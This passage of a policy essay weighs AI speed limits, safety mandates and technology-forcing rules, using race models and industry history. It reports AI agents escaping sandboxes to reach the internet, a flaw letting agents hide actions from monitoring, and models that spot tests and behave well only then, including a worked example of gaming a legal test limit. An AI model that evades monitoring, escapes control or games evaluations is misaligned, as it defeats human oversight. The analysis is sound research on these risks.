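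In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws and tightened its network controls before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards,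 but they had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI's pauses mostly produced better security and monitoring. These can stop a misaligned model from doing damage, but they don't give it better goals. The companies also had strong commercial reasons to prevent another incident, so it is impossible to know how much of the work they would have done anyway.

The pauses lasted only weeks, which was too short for researchers to run out of problems or for much overhang to build up. Anthropic has decided to delay training its next model until at least January, which could provide a somewhat longer test if the company publishes what its researchers do with the time.

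## What models of an AI race predict a rule would do

No government has yet limited how fast AI developers may go, so nobody can measure how a limit would affect a race between them. Economists have tried to predict the effect with mathematical models. They write down what each company wants and what it can do, then calculate what it would choose given what it expects its rivals to choose. The results can show which rules would change a company's decision if the economists' assumptions are right. Those assumptions include that AI is dangerous and that companies are racing, so the models can't be used as evidence for either.

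### A prize for arriving first

The basic result comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Taking care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Every team can therefore improve its chance of winning by taking less care, and it knows its rivals can do the same.

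How careful the teams remain depends on how close the race is and how much they mind losing. The second quantity, called enmity, is 0 if a team would be just as happy for a rival to win safely, and 1 if a rival's win would be as bad as a disaster. When the teams can see each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. If the leader took more care than that, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 83%.

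Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a very large danger would not stop companies from racing if the disaster hurt them all equally. Suppose two companies are ready to launch, and whichever goes first wins a prize of 100 and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each company loses 1,000. On average, going first is worth −100 and going second is worth −200, so each company wants to go first, although both would be better off if neither launched. If each would lose 10,000 instead, the values become −1,900 and −2,000. Going first is still better by 100, because the expected loss from the catastrophe is the same for both companies whichever one launches first.

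Tan calls the conditions in which companies launch at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. But the size of the catastrophe cancels out of a company's decision only if its rival would launch regardless, and if the rival's launch would be just as dangerous. If holding back would persuade the rival to hold back too, the size of the catastrophe does affect the decision.

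Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that this kind of race depends on the number of firms. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Firms expect to gain from building the AI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they race even though they expect a net loss. Dziuda's explanation, reported by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

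### How much risk a month of delay removes

These results show why companies might go too fast, but not how much a speed limit would help. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate this. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models competing developers through the takeoff period, until AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research.

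Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, at the rate

dS/dt = σ · y(s)

Here s is the share of compute that goes to safety, and σ is the knowledge researchers gain per month at the normal share of 5%. y(s) adjusts this rate for a higher or lower share. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Quadrupling safety compute therefore makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

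The hazard, λ, is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e⁻ˢ

F is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model that capable in use at all. The second term is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it rises with the speed of progress. Safety knowledge reduces both. Gan sets σ at 0.086, so a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. H is the total hazard over the whole takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

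Gan then defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which H falls when the takeoff lasts one month longer. In symbols, V = H′(x)/τ(x), where H′(x) is the hazard that a little more capability research adds and τ(x) is the number of months by which that research shortens the takeoff.

V combines a benefit and a harm of an extra month. Researchers learn more, so they are better prepared for every later model, but people are also exposed to existing models for another month. In Gan's main case, at racing speed, the extra knowledge lowers the hazard by about 10.8 percent a month and the extra exposure raises it by 2.6 percent, for a net reduction of a little over 8 percent. A percent here means 0.01 on the total H, which isn't quite the same as a percentage point of catastrophe risk.

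### Why a racing company refuses the month

A company that cared only about survival would accept any delay with a positive V. The companies in Gan's model also want money soon and a prize that only one of them can win. Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies those odds by about 2.5.

Suppose N companies are level and one considers finishing a month sooner. Its money arrives earlier, which is worth the monthly interest rate, r. Its odds of the prize also improve, and this raises its expected value by κ(N−1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. Against that, it adds hazard. But only one of the N companies has sped up, so the industry's total rises by V/N and not by V. The company will take the extra month of delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides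 by N gives the hurdle that a month of delay has to clear:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With Gan's values of three companies, an interest rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a month's lead raises a company's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 35%. This increases the company's value by 2.5 percent on average. Receiving the money a month earlier adds 0.25 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent. Because the company counts only a third of the hazard, a month of delay is worthwhile to it only if the delay removes three times that percentage of the hazard. The formula gives the same answer: 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent a month.

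If one rule sets the same pace for every company, none loses its place in the race by slowing down, and the industry has to count all of the hazard. The hurdle is then r, or 0.25 percent. A racing company therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the same companies would if they decided together.

### Speed limits and safety mandates

The table gives Gan's results for several changes. The 16 and 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

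| Change | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Every company must put 25% of compute into safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| Common speed limit, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early no longer helps win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
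| Common speed limit, no cap on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The safety mandate reduces risk, but by less than it would if companies didn't respond by racing harder. When safety research makes each model less dangerous, a month of delay removes less hazard, so companies have more reason to speed up. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that risk would have fallen to about 46% if the companies had kept capability research at half of their compute. Their speeding up cancels about a quarter of that reduction. The White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but sets no speed limit, would not slow the race in this model either.

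Gan probably overstates this response. A company that spends 25% of its compute on safety and 75% on capability research has none left to serve customers. Companies in Gan's model are willing to do this because they earn no income from customers during the takeoff. Real developers depend on that income, so they would be less able to speed up.

Of the figures in the table, the 6% is the least useful to a single government, because it requires rivals to devote almost no compute to capability research for nearly six years. Progress continues under that limit only because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, growing about 2,900-fold by the end. The same assumption means that mild limits achieve little. Cutting research from 50% to 25% of compute delays the end of the takeoff by only four months.

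American rules alone might gain only about a year, so the 12-month row is the fairer comparison. A one-year speed limit cuts the risk by 28 points, and the safety mandate cuts it by 21. By these figures, a government that could not slow its developers would still have a good reason to require safety work. With no cap on the delay, combining a speed limit with the 25% mandate lowers the risk to 4.1%.

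Two rows of the table change companies' incentives without setting a pace. Perfect liability would make each company count the whole hazard it adds, and the risk would fall to 33%. To model prize-sharing, Gan cuts the prize by two-thirds. Companies then reduce research to 8.4% of compute and the risk falls to 48.7%, about as far as with the one-year speed limit. Tan also recommends both measures, and suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. Both measures depend on what companies believe. Liability can prevent an existential catastrophe only by deterring companies beforehand, as Tan accepts, and prize-sharing works only if companies expect that they will really have to give up their winnings.

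### Seat belts and careless driving

Economists have argued about this kind of response since 1975, when Sam Peltzman published *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. In the 1960s the US government had begun to require seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman compared actual deaths with the number he projected from earlier trends, and found that the rules had not reduced them. He argued that drivers who felt safer took more risks. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

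Later studies disagree about the size of the effect. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared seat-belt use across US states and found that it reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government's road-safety agency had claimed. They found no significant evidence that people who wore belts drove more carelessly. In 2006 Clifford Winston and two colleagues, whose conclusion was closer to Peltzman's, found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster.

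So changes in behaviour can cancel all of a safety rule's benefit, but often they don't. Gan's estimate that faster racing cancels roughly a quarter to a third of a safety improvement falls between these results. AI developers may have more reason than drivers to respond to a rule by taking more risk, because a driver who speeds risks his own life, while a developer in Gan's model counts only a third of the danger it creates and has a large prize to gain.

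### When delay adds to the danger

In Gan's model, delay reduces risk only because researchers keep learning. If σ is zero, each extra month only adds exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. Finishing sooner is also safer, and V is negative, if all the danger comes from models in use, at a constant rate, and none from moving to stronger ones.

When Belrose and Karnofsky argue over whether researchers could make use of a pause, they are in effect disagreeing about σ. Gan's model doesn't settle the argument, because it assumes that a month of safety research always adds the same amount of knowledge, even in the 60th month of a slowdown in which capability has hardly moved. If researchers ran out of useful problems after a year, much of a 69-month takeoff would add exposure but little knowledge. The one-year limit depends much less on this assumption.

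A short takeoff also makes delay less valuable, because the same total danger is spread over fewer months. If a full-speed takeoff lasts nine months, the exposure part of V at racing speed rises from 2.6 to 6.4 percent a month, while the knowledge part barely changes.

These results are less precise than their decimals suggest, because the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from an example the AI Futures Project invented. Gan also took a 40% risk figure from that example and set σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would produce it. If the full-speed risk is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

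The strength of competition is also an assumption. Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their compute into capability research, then chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to make companies race this fast, but it is not evidence that competition does so. No value of κ works if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, because impatience and disregard for harm to others would then push companies past the assumed speed even without competition.

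For the same reason, Gan's estimate of how much of the extra risk comes from the prize needs care. Removing the advantage of arriving early eliminates 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule if it is done first. If companies are first made to count all the hazard they add, removing that advantage afterwards eliminates only 39%. The two causes multiply each other, so whichever is removed first accounts for most of the gap. Gan reports an average of 65% across the two orders, or 44% if the full-speed risk is 25%. The 91% is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing between prize-sharing and liability.

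### One careful company

Gan finds that if a single company slows to the pace of the common rule and its rivals are free to respond, the rivals cut capability research from 50% to 35% of compute, and the overall risk falls from 75% to 57%. Most of that drop comes from what the careful company does itself, since the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had not slowed. The other two companies still produce their two-thirds of the hazard, which the first company cannot remove however careful it is.

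Eighteen points is a large improvement, but almost all of the loss would fall on the company that slowed down. It would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in a hundred. Even if all three companies promised to go slowly, each could gain by breaking the promise, so Gan expects a voluntary pledge to fail.

Theory doesn't settle whether competitors would follow a company that becomes more careful. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, competitors respond to a small step toward caution by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value, and by speeding up if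 it is small. With Gan's numbers, they do neither.

### When companies can watch each other

The companies in Gan's model choose a pace once, so they can't slow down on condition that a rival does the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle, and the danger grows as the firm moves further beyond that limit. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β.

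Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is compared with what it earns. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these limits, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what they expect each other to do.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would earn more if they both held back. But a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. That difference of less than 2% is enough to keep the race going. In this middle range, a law might only need to convince each firm that the other will slow down, which is close to what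 Carlsmith hopes. At lower hazards, a law would have to compel firms to slow down, because racing really is more profitable.

The low-hazard case should worry regulators most. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits from a disaster, so a danger small enough for them to ignore can still be far too large for everyone else. The paper does not estimate which hazard range real AI companies are in.

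Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide a new capability for six months, it can break an agreement and race for that long before its rival notices. If the rival, still doing safety research, advances at half of top speed, the firm will gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, and it will keep that lead even if the rival then starts racing too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by shortening the delay before rivals find out, but only if the evaluators told other companies what they saw.

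An older paper, *Racing to the precipice*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that teams are more dangerous when they know more about each other. Teams in its model make one decision and can't react later, so a team that learns it is narrowly behind can catch up only by cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a cheat by racing in return, so a firm has a reason not to cheat if others can see what it does. Development that lasts many months looks more like their model, so openness is probably safer, except perhaps just before the end of the race.

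Gan considers the extreme case in which every company publishes all its capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead, and each one's research would speed up everyone's progress. The companies would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. This supports Plan A's requirement that companies publish their research, but only if publication is complete and prompt. A company that kept some work private or published late would regain its head start. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out.

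Limits on compute have less straightforward effects than limits on pace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but that the effect on risk changes at the critical number of firms. When there are few competitors, a firm with more resources may spend some of them on safety, so a cap on compute could delay powerful AI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. This is a concern for anyone drafting a cap, because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

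### Standards that fall on the wrong company

Many companies that sell AI products adapt a model that another company trained. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a safety standard that applies only to the company adapting the model. They find that if the standard is weak, the product can end up less safe than with no standard.

The simplest version of their model shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer and an app company split revenue equally, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 2, and adding safety costs each company the square of the amount it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.5, the product reaches a safety level of 1, and each company earns 0.75. Now suppose the law requires the app company to bring the product to 0.9. The developer stops spending on safety because it knows the app company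 must make up the difference. The app company adds all 0.9 and still makes a profit of 0.09. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

Requirements for both companies can fix this. If the law makes the developer provide 0.6 and requires 1.2 from the finished product, each company adds 0.6 and earns 0.84. The product is safer and both companies earn more than with no rule, because each can count on the other to contribute. In a larger example with three app companies, Laufer and colleagues find that a standard for the app companies alone reduces safety in two of the three products, while standards for every company avoid this.

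*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) looks at a similar market and does not find the backfiring effect. In its model, minimum standards increase spending on safety whether they apply to the developer or to the companies using the developer's AI model. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to differences in modeling, such as including competition between those companies and using a different formula for the cost of safety. Without regulation, the developer may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its safety work.

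Tsoy's result covers everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Companies can reduce everyday failures by collecting more training data, and they lose money when customers notice them. But more data may not fix a model that behaves well in tests and has the wrong goal, and customers may not notice the problem. Laufer and colleagues' warning applies more readily to alignment. An app company can't repair the goals of a frontier model, and no app company is involved when a developer uses a model internally, so a rule meant to improve alignment has to bind the developer.

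In Tsoy's model, strict standards cut profits and might drive the developer out of the market. That would be a loss if the developer were a travel agency, but in Gan's model of an AI race, having fewer competitors reduces the risk. Going from three racing companies to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, about as much as forcing all three to spend a quarter of their compute on safety.

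## Did rules in other industries produce new safety techniques?

In Gan's race model, a law can add months of safety research or give it more compute, but each month or unit of compute still yields knowledge at a fixed rate. Governments have tried to raise that rate in other industries with technology-forcing rules. Such a rule sets a standard that no existing product meets, so an industry has to invent one that does. If this worked for alignment, a law could speed up safety research without slowing capability progress. The best evidence on whether a law can do this comes from pollution control.

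### The catalytic converter

In 1970 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that new cars emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt hydrocarbons by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. No car then on sale could meet these limits. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, said the law could do "irreparable damage to the American economy".

The industry missed the deadlines. The law let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year, and Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the hearings and technical assessments the agency used between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to do so. The EPA's first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, gave carmakers the extra year but set tough interim limits. According to *Time*, the compromise "outraged both sides about equally". In 1977 Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit until 1980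 and the other two until 1981, and allowed two and a half times as much nitrogen oxide as first planned.

The technique arrived much sooner. To meet the interim limits, most carmakers fitted their 1975 models with catalytic converters, which turn harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones. By 1981, there was a version that dealt with all three pollutants. Reaching the 90% cut added about $746 to the cost of a car. Thirty years after the law, every new American car removed more than 95% of the three pollutants.

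In *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) tested whether the law caused the invention. They collected 2,098 patents on car emission control that companies applied for between 1970 and 1998. They measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of the equipment a car needed to comply, and allowed for the total number of car patents in case companies were inventing more car technology overall.

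Patents rose steeply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s and then climbed again. Stricter rules were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the time of the two most demanding laws, and the association was stronger in the first period. It turned slightly negative from 1978 to 1981, after Congress had granted the delay. Both carmakers and parts suppliers responded to the rules.

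The timing fits the view that the law drove the research, but the study has no comparison group of similar companies that faced no rule. The cost of compliance is also an awkward measure of strictness, since it depends partly on what companies invent. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the extra research displaced other research. That would matter a great deal for alignment, because the same few people might do both kinds.

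The catalytic converter predated the law. The engineer Eugene Houdry had built one in the 1950s, but the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst. Carmakers preferred to adjust their engines, and gave that up only when the law set strict limits. The government also dealt with the lead. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, notes that from 1974 the EPA introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol in new cars with converters. A history of Los Angeles smog on the website Resilience argues that the federal law gets too much of the credit, because California was pushing carmakers to meet tough standards in the same years. That is still an argument for regulation, though by a state government.

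### Scrubbers at power stations

Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes it by passing the exhaust gas through a substance such as wet limestone. Power stations in London used the method as early as 1926, yet until the 1970s most electricity companies preferred to build taller chimneys or burn lower-sulphur coal.

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, drew on patents, government laboratory budgets, conference papers, interviews with experts, and records of cost and performance. After strict federal standards for new power stations in the 1970s, the number of US companies selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen. Taylor and colleagues conclude that regulation, and even the expectation of it, prompted more invention than public research spending did. Companies also learned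 to run scrubbers more cheaply as they used more of them, which laboratory work alone could not have achieved.

The wording of the rule affected what companies invented. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) uses data from individual plants to measure the effects of scrubber patents. Before 1990, the law required new plants to install scrubbers. Patents from that period made scrubbers cheaper to operate, but Popp found little evidence that they removed more pollution. From the 1990s, companies could sell permits for any pollution they avoided, so they could make money from more effective scrubbers. Patents from that decade did improve pollution removal.

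An AI law that required a particular test or training method would probably have the same effect as the earlier scrubber rule. Developers would find cheaper ways to run the test but would have little reason to look for a better one.

### Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the main example of a technology-forcing rule shared between countries. Its members agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and solvents. Some commentators say this was easy because industry already had substitutes.

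Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested that claim. She listed 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, then counted the patents and scientific articles that mentioned them each year. She compared them with 28 molecules that had similar industrial uses and earlier trends but no connection to ozone. If chemists were just publishing more in the 1990s, mentions of both groups should have risen together.

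Before the agreement, an average of 5.4 patents a year mentioned each substitute. From 1988 to 1992, the number was about 21 a year higher than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400%. The number of articles rose by more than 500%.

These figures exaggerate the effect because 40% of the patents mention more than one molecule, so they count more than once. Dugoua also treated all 14 substitutes as a single unit and compared it with a weighted mix of other chemicals that had a similar earlier history. This method gave lower but still large estimates, which are safer to quote: patents rose by about 135% and articles by about 180%.

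Patents rose gradually, and the effect became statistically clear in 1989. If companies had been hiding finished inventions until the treaty made them valuable, patents would have jumped at once in 1988. Public alarm about the ozone hole doesn't explain the rise either, since patents on substitutes that never appeared in consumer products grew about as much as the rest.

Chemists had known of the substitutes for decades, but they did not know whether all of them were safe to breathe, how to make them cheaply or how to adapt existing refrigerators to them. Manufacturers began researching these questions in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, when they estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw no sign of regulation. Dugoua therefore thinks the treaty restarted research that companies could have done earlier but had no reason to fund.

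The treaty also began modestly, with members promising in 1987 only to halve CFC use by 1998. As research lowered the expected cost of deeper cuts, they agreed in 1990 and 1992 to a complete ban. Members restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out and threatened to ban imports of products made with CFCs, which gave those countries a reason to join. Within a decade, CFC production had fallen by more than 80%.

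Companies solved the problem the treaty addressed, ozone depletion, but contributed to global warming. Many of the new chemicals were hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, so governments had to agree in 2016 to phase those down as well.

### Airbags and electric cars

Other technology-forcing rules failed, including one that applied to the same carmakers in the same years as the Clean Air Act. In 1970 the US road-safety agency required cars to protect front-seat occupants automatically by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. According to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, General Motors put airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets for testing and ordered sensors for 100,000 more cars. It sold about 10,000 between 1974 and 1976, then gave up. Airbags returned as standard equipment only in 1988,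 about 15 years late, after buyers had become willing to pay for safety.

The rule did lead to invention. Lee and colleagues found that car safety patents increased as the rules became more expensive to meet, much as emissions patents had. But carmakers still didn't install the airbags. A government that judged a rule by counting patents or published alignment papers could think it was working even if nobody used the results.

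The economists Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to the regulators' credibility. The road-safety agency could postpone its own deadline, so carmakers had good reason to lobby it. The EPA could grant only one year, and anything more needed an act of Congress. Even so, companies disagreed about how seriously to take the EPA. *Regulator credibility*, an online summary of this research, says that General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission control, but that Chrysler may not have because it did not expect the government to enforce the law. Lee and colleagues think this explanation leaves out the difference in how hard airbags and converters were to develop.

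California's zero-emission vehicle mandate of 1990 failed mostly for the second reason. It required the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold in the state emission-free in 1998, rising to 10% in 2003. The target was clear, and California had a record of enforcing its rules. But only battery-powered cars could meet it, and the batteries of the day were heavy, expensive and quick to run down. In 1996, after an expert panel reported that better batteries would not be ready in time, the state dropped the requirements for the years before 2003, and it later weakened the 2003 requirements too. General Motors leased about 1,100 of its EV1 electric cars to drivers, then took them back and crushed most of them.

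Lee and colleagues count the mandate as a success because it led carmakers to develop electric cars, and in the long run they may be right. But electric cars reached a mass market only in the 2010s, with lithium-ion batteries that other companies had first developed for portable electronics. A 15-year delay is tolerable for clean cars, but a rule meant to produce alignment techniques before dangerous AI arrives would be useless if the techniques came 15 years late.

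### Whether alignment could have such a standard

The rules that worked had a target that anyone could measure, a technical approach that engineers already had some reason to think would work, and a penalty that companies expected to face if they missed the target. The rules for cars and power stations also created suppliers that could profit from solving the problem. Engelhard, which made catalysts, and Corning, which made the ceramic parts that hold them, wanted strict emission limits to stay in force even when carmakers did not.

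Alignment compares worst with these industries on measurement. Any car's emissions can be measured in grams per mile, but there is no agreed unit for how far a model's goals differ from those its developers intended, and tests only sample the model's behaviour. A law could limit particular failures, such as how often a model cheats on programming tasks. Such limits would be useful, but a model could meet all of them and still have the wrong goals, much as hydrofluorocarbons met the ozone standard but still warmed the climate.

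Researchers know more about how to fix some AI failures than others. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, copies of Claude reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour for which people had written tests. For failures like these, a legal limit might make companies finish and apply methods that already partly work, as the Clean Air Act did. Nobody has an equivalent of Houdry's converter for a system that is better than its overseers at research and deception. A deadline for aligning such a system would be closer to California's mandate for electric cars in 1998. Amodei's capability thresholds would set no deadline, but they could stop development without producing new safety techniques.

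A penalty is credible only if the government could tolerate the consequences of imposing it. Congress would not have shut down the Detroit carmakers, and they knew it, which is one reason the deadlines were postponed. Blocking a frontier developer's next model would hurt the public less, because people could keep using the current one. But officials who fear losing a lead over China would be under pressure to grant extensions. The ozone treaty reduced this problem by starting with a cut that companies thought they could manage and raising it later. AI rules could also start with modest requirements, though the treaty's members had years to raise their target and could check CFC production at every stage.

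In AI, the suppliers are the least developed part. A carmaker could buy a catalytic converter and bolt it to the exhaust. An outside company can sell an AI developer tests or monitoring software, but to change a model's goals it would need access to the model and its training, which developers guard closely. So a legal limit on observed misbehaviour would probably produce monitoring first, because suppliers can sell it and developers can add it to a finished model. Like a scrubber on a smokestack, monitoring acts on the output and doesn't change the process that produces it.

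A rule could improve safety without producing new techniques, by getting developers to use existing ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. Similarly, the scrubbing technique used in London existed for more than 40 years before American law made its use common. The historical record is better evidence that rules can spread and improve a known method than that they can produce a new one.

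### When a model recognises the test

A car can detect that it is being tested only if someone designs it to. Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that detected the conditions of an official test and reduced emissions only then, as Srinivasan mentions in a paper on environmental rules and the car industry.

An AI model can learn to do this without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that over the previous year models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. By July, Casper and Mindermann were describing behaviour that undermines human control, including this awareness of tests, as a major practical obstacle to safety testing. They add that developers increasingly use AI systems to run the tests, so people may not understand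 how the results came about.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study on training models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or hiding what they had done. In tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this belief made the models behave better. So probably only part of the improvement was real, and it is impossible to tell how much from the score alone.

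A legal limit would make this worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model cheats on 20% of tasks when it thinks nobody is checking and never cheats when it recognises a test, and that the law allows it to cheat in at most 5% of official tests. Its developer could meet the limit by reducing the cheating to a quarter of its present level. The model could also meet it by learning to recognise three-quarters of the tests, which would leave its behaviour everywhere else unchanged. A developer that trains the model to improve its score rewards both changes equally, and may not know which one it got.

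Tests still have some value. OpenAI found, as mentioned earlier, that models with better test scores also behaved better in real use. But OpenAI was trying to learn from its tests. When permission to train or sell a model depends on the score, companies have much more reason to improve the score itself.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads. A regulator could do something similar by examining samples of a model's real work, which is easiest inside the developer's own offices, where customers' privacy is not at stake. This would catch fairly common behaviour but miss a model that behaves well for years and acts differently only when it has an opportunity that no sample contains.

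### Paying for the research

If nobody can write a good standard for results, a government can instead require AI companies to put money and compute into alignment research, or provide those resources itself. Money and compute are far easier to measure than alignment.

The most detailed proposal for mandatory safety research is the AI Futures Project's plan to reserve a quarter of a company's compute for it. Under Gan's assumptions, raising the share from 5% to 25% would make safety researchers learn only about 1.6 times as fast. No frontier developer is under such a requirement, so there are no results to examine.

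The closest example in AI is a voluntary promise OpenAI made in 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on how to align superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its share. A law with auditors could have enforced the promised share, but it could not have made the company put its best people on the work or stopped it from relabelling research it wanted to do anyway as alignment work.

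Public grants avoid the relabelling because the government chooses the projects. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the largest international fund of this kind, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen its first 60 projects in eight countries. Researchers could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also received free computing power.

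The first projects have had less than a year, which is too little time to judge their contribution to alignment. Casper and Mindermann report that investment in AI in 2026 is on course to exceed the yearly output of a top-30 national economy. That would put it above $400 billion, more than 10,000 times the size of the fund. A government that wanted to speed up alignment research could therefore multiply the fund by ten without noticeably delaying the industry.

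*Control of SO2 emissions from power plants* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that regulation did more than public research money to prompt invention in scrubbers. This seems to be weak evidence against grants for alignment research, because the power companies already had a decades-old technique and a pollutant that anyone could measure, and lacked a reason to spend. Alignment researchers lack the measure and much of the technique, and regulators can't write a standard that rewards work on either until somebody knows what it should require.

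Grants also have weaknesses. University researchers rarely get to study the internals of the most capable models, and a fund that takes money from OpenAI may hesitate to support work that embarrasses the company. Still, a grant can pay for developing tests that a model cannot recognise as tests, or ways to check its goals without relying on its behaviour. A technology-forcing rule for alignment would need one of these methods before it could work.

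## What safety regulation did in aviation, nuclear power and medicines

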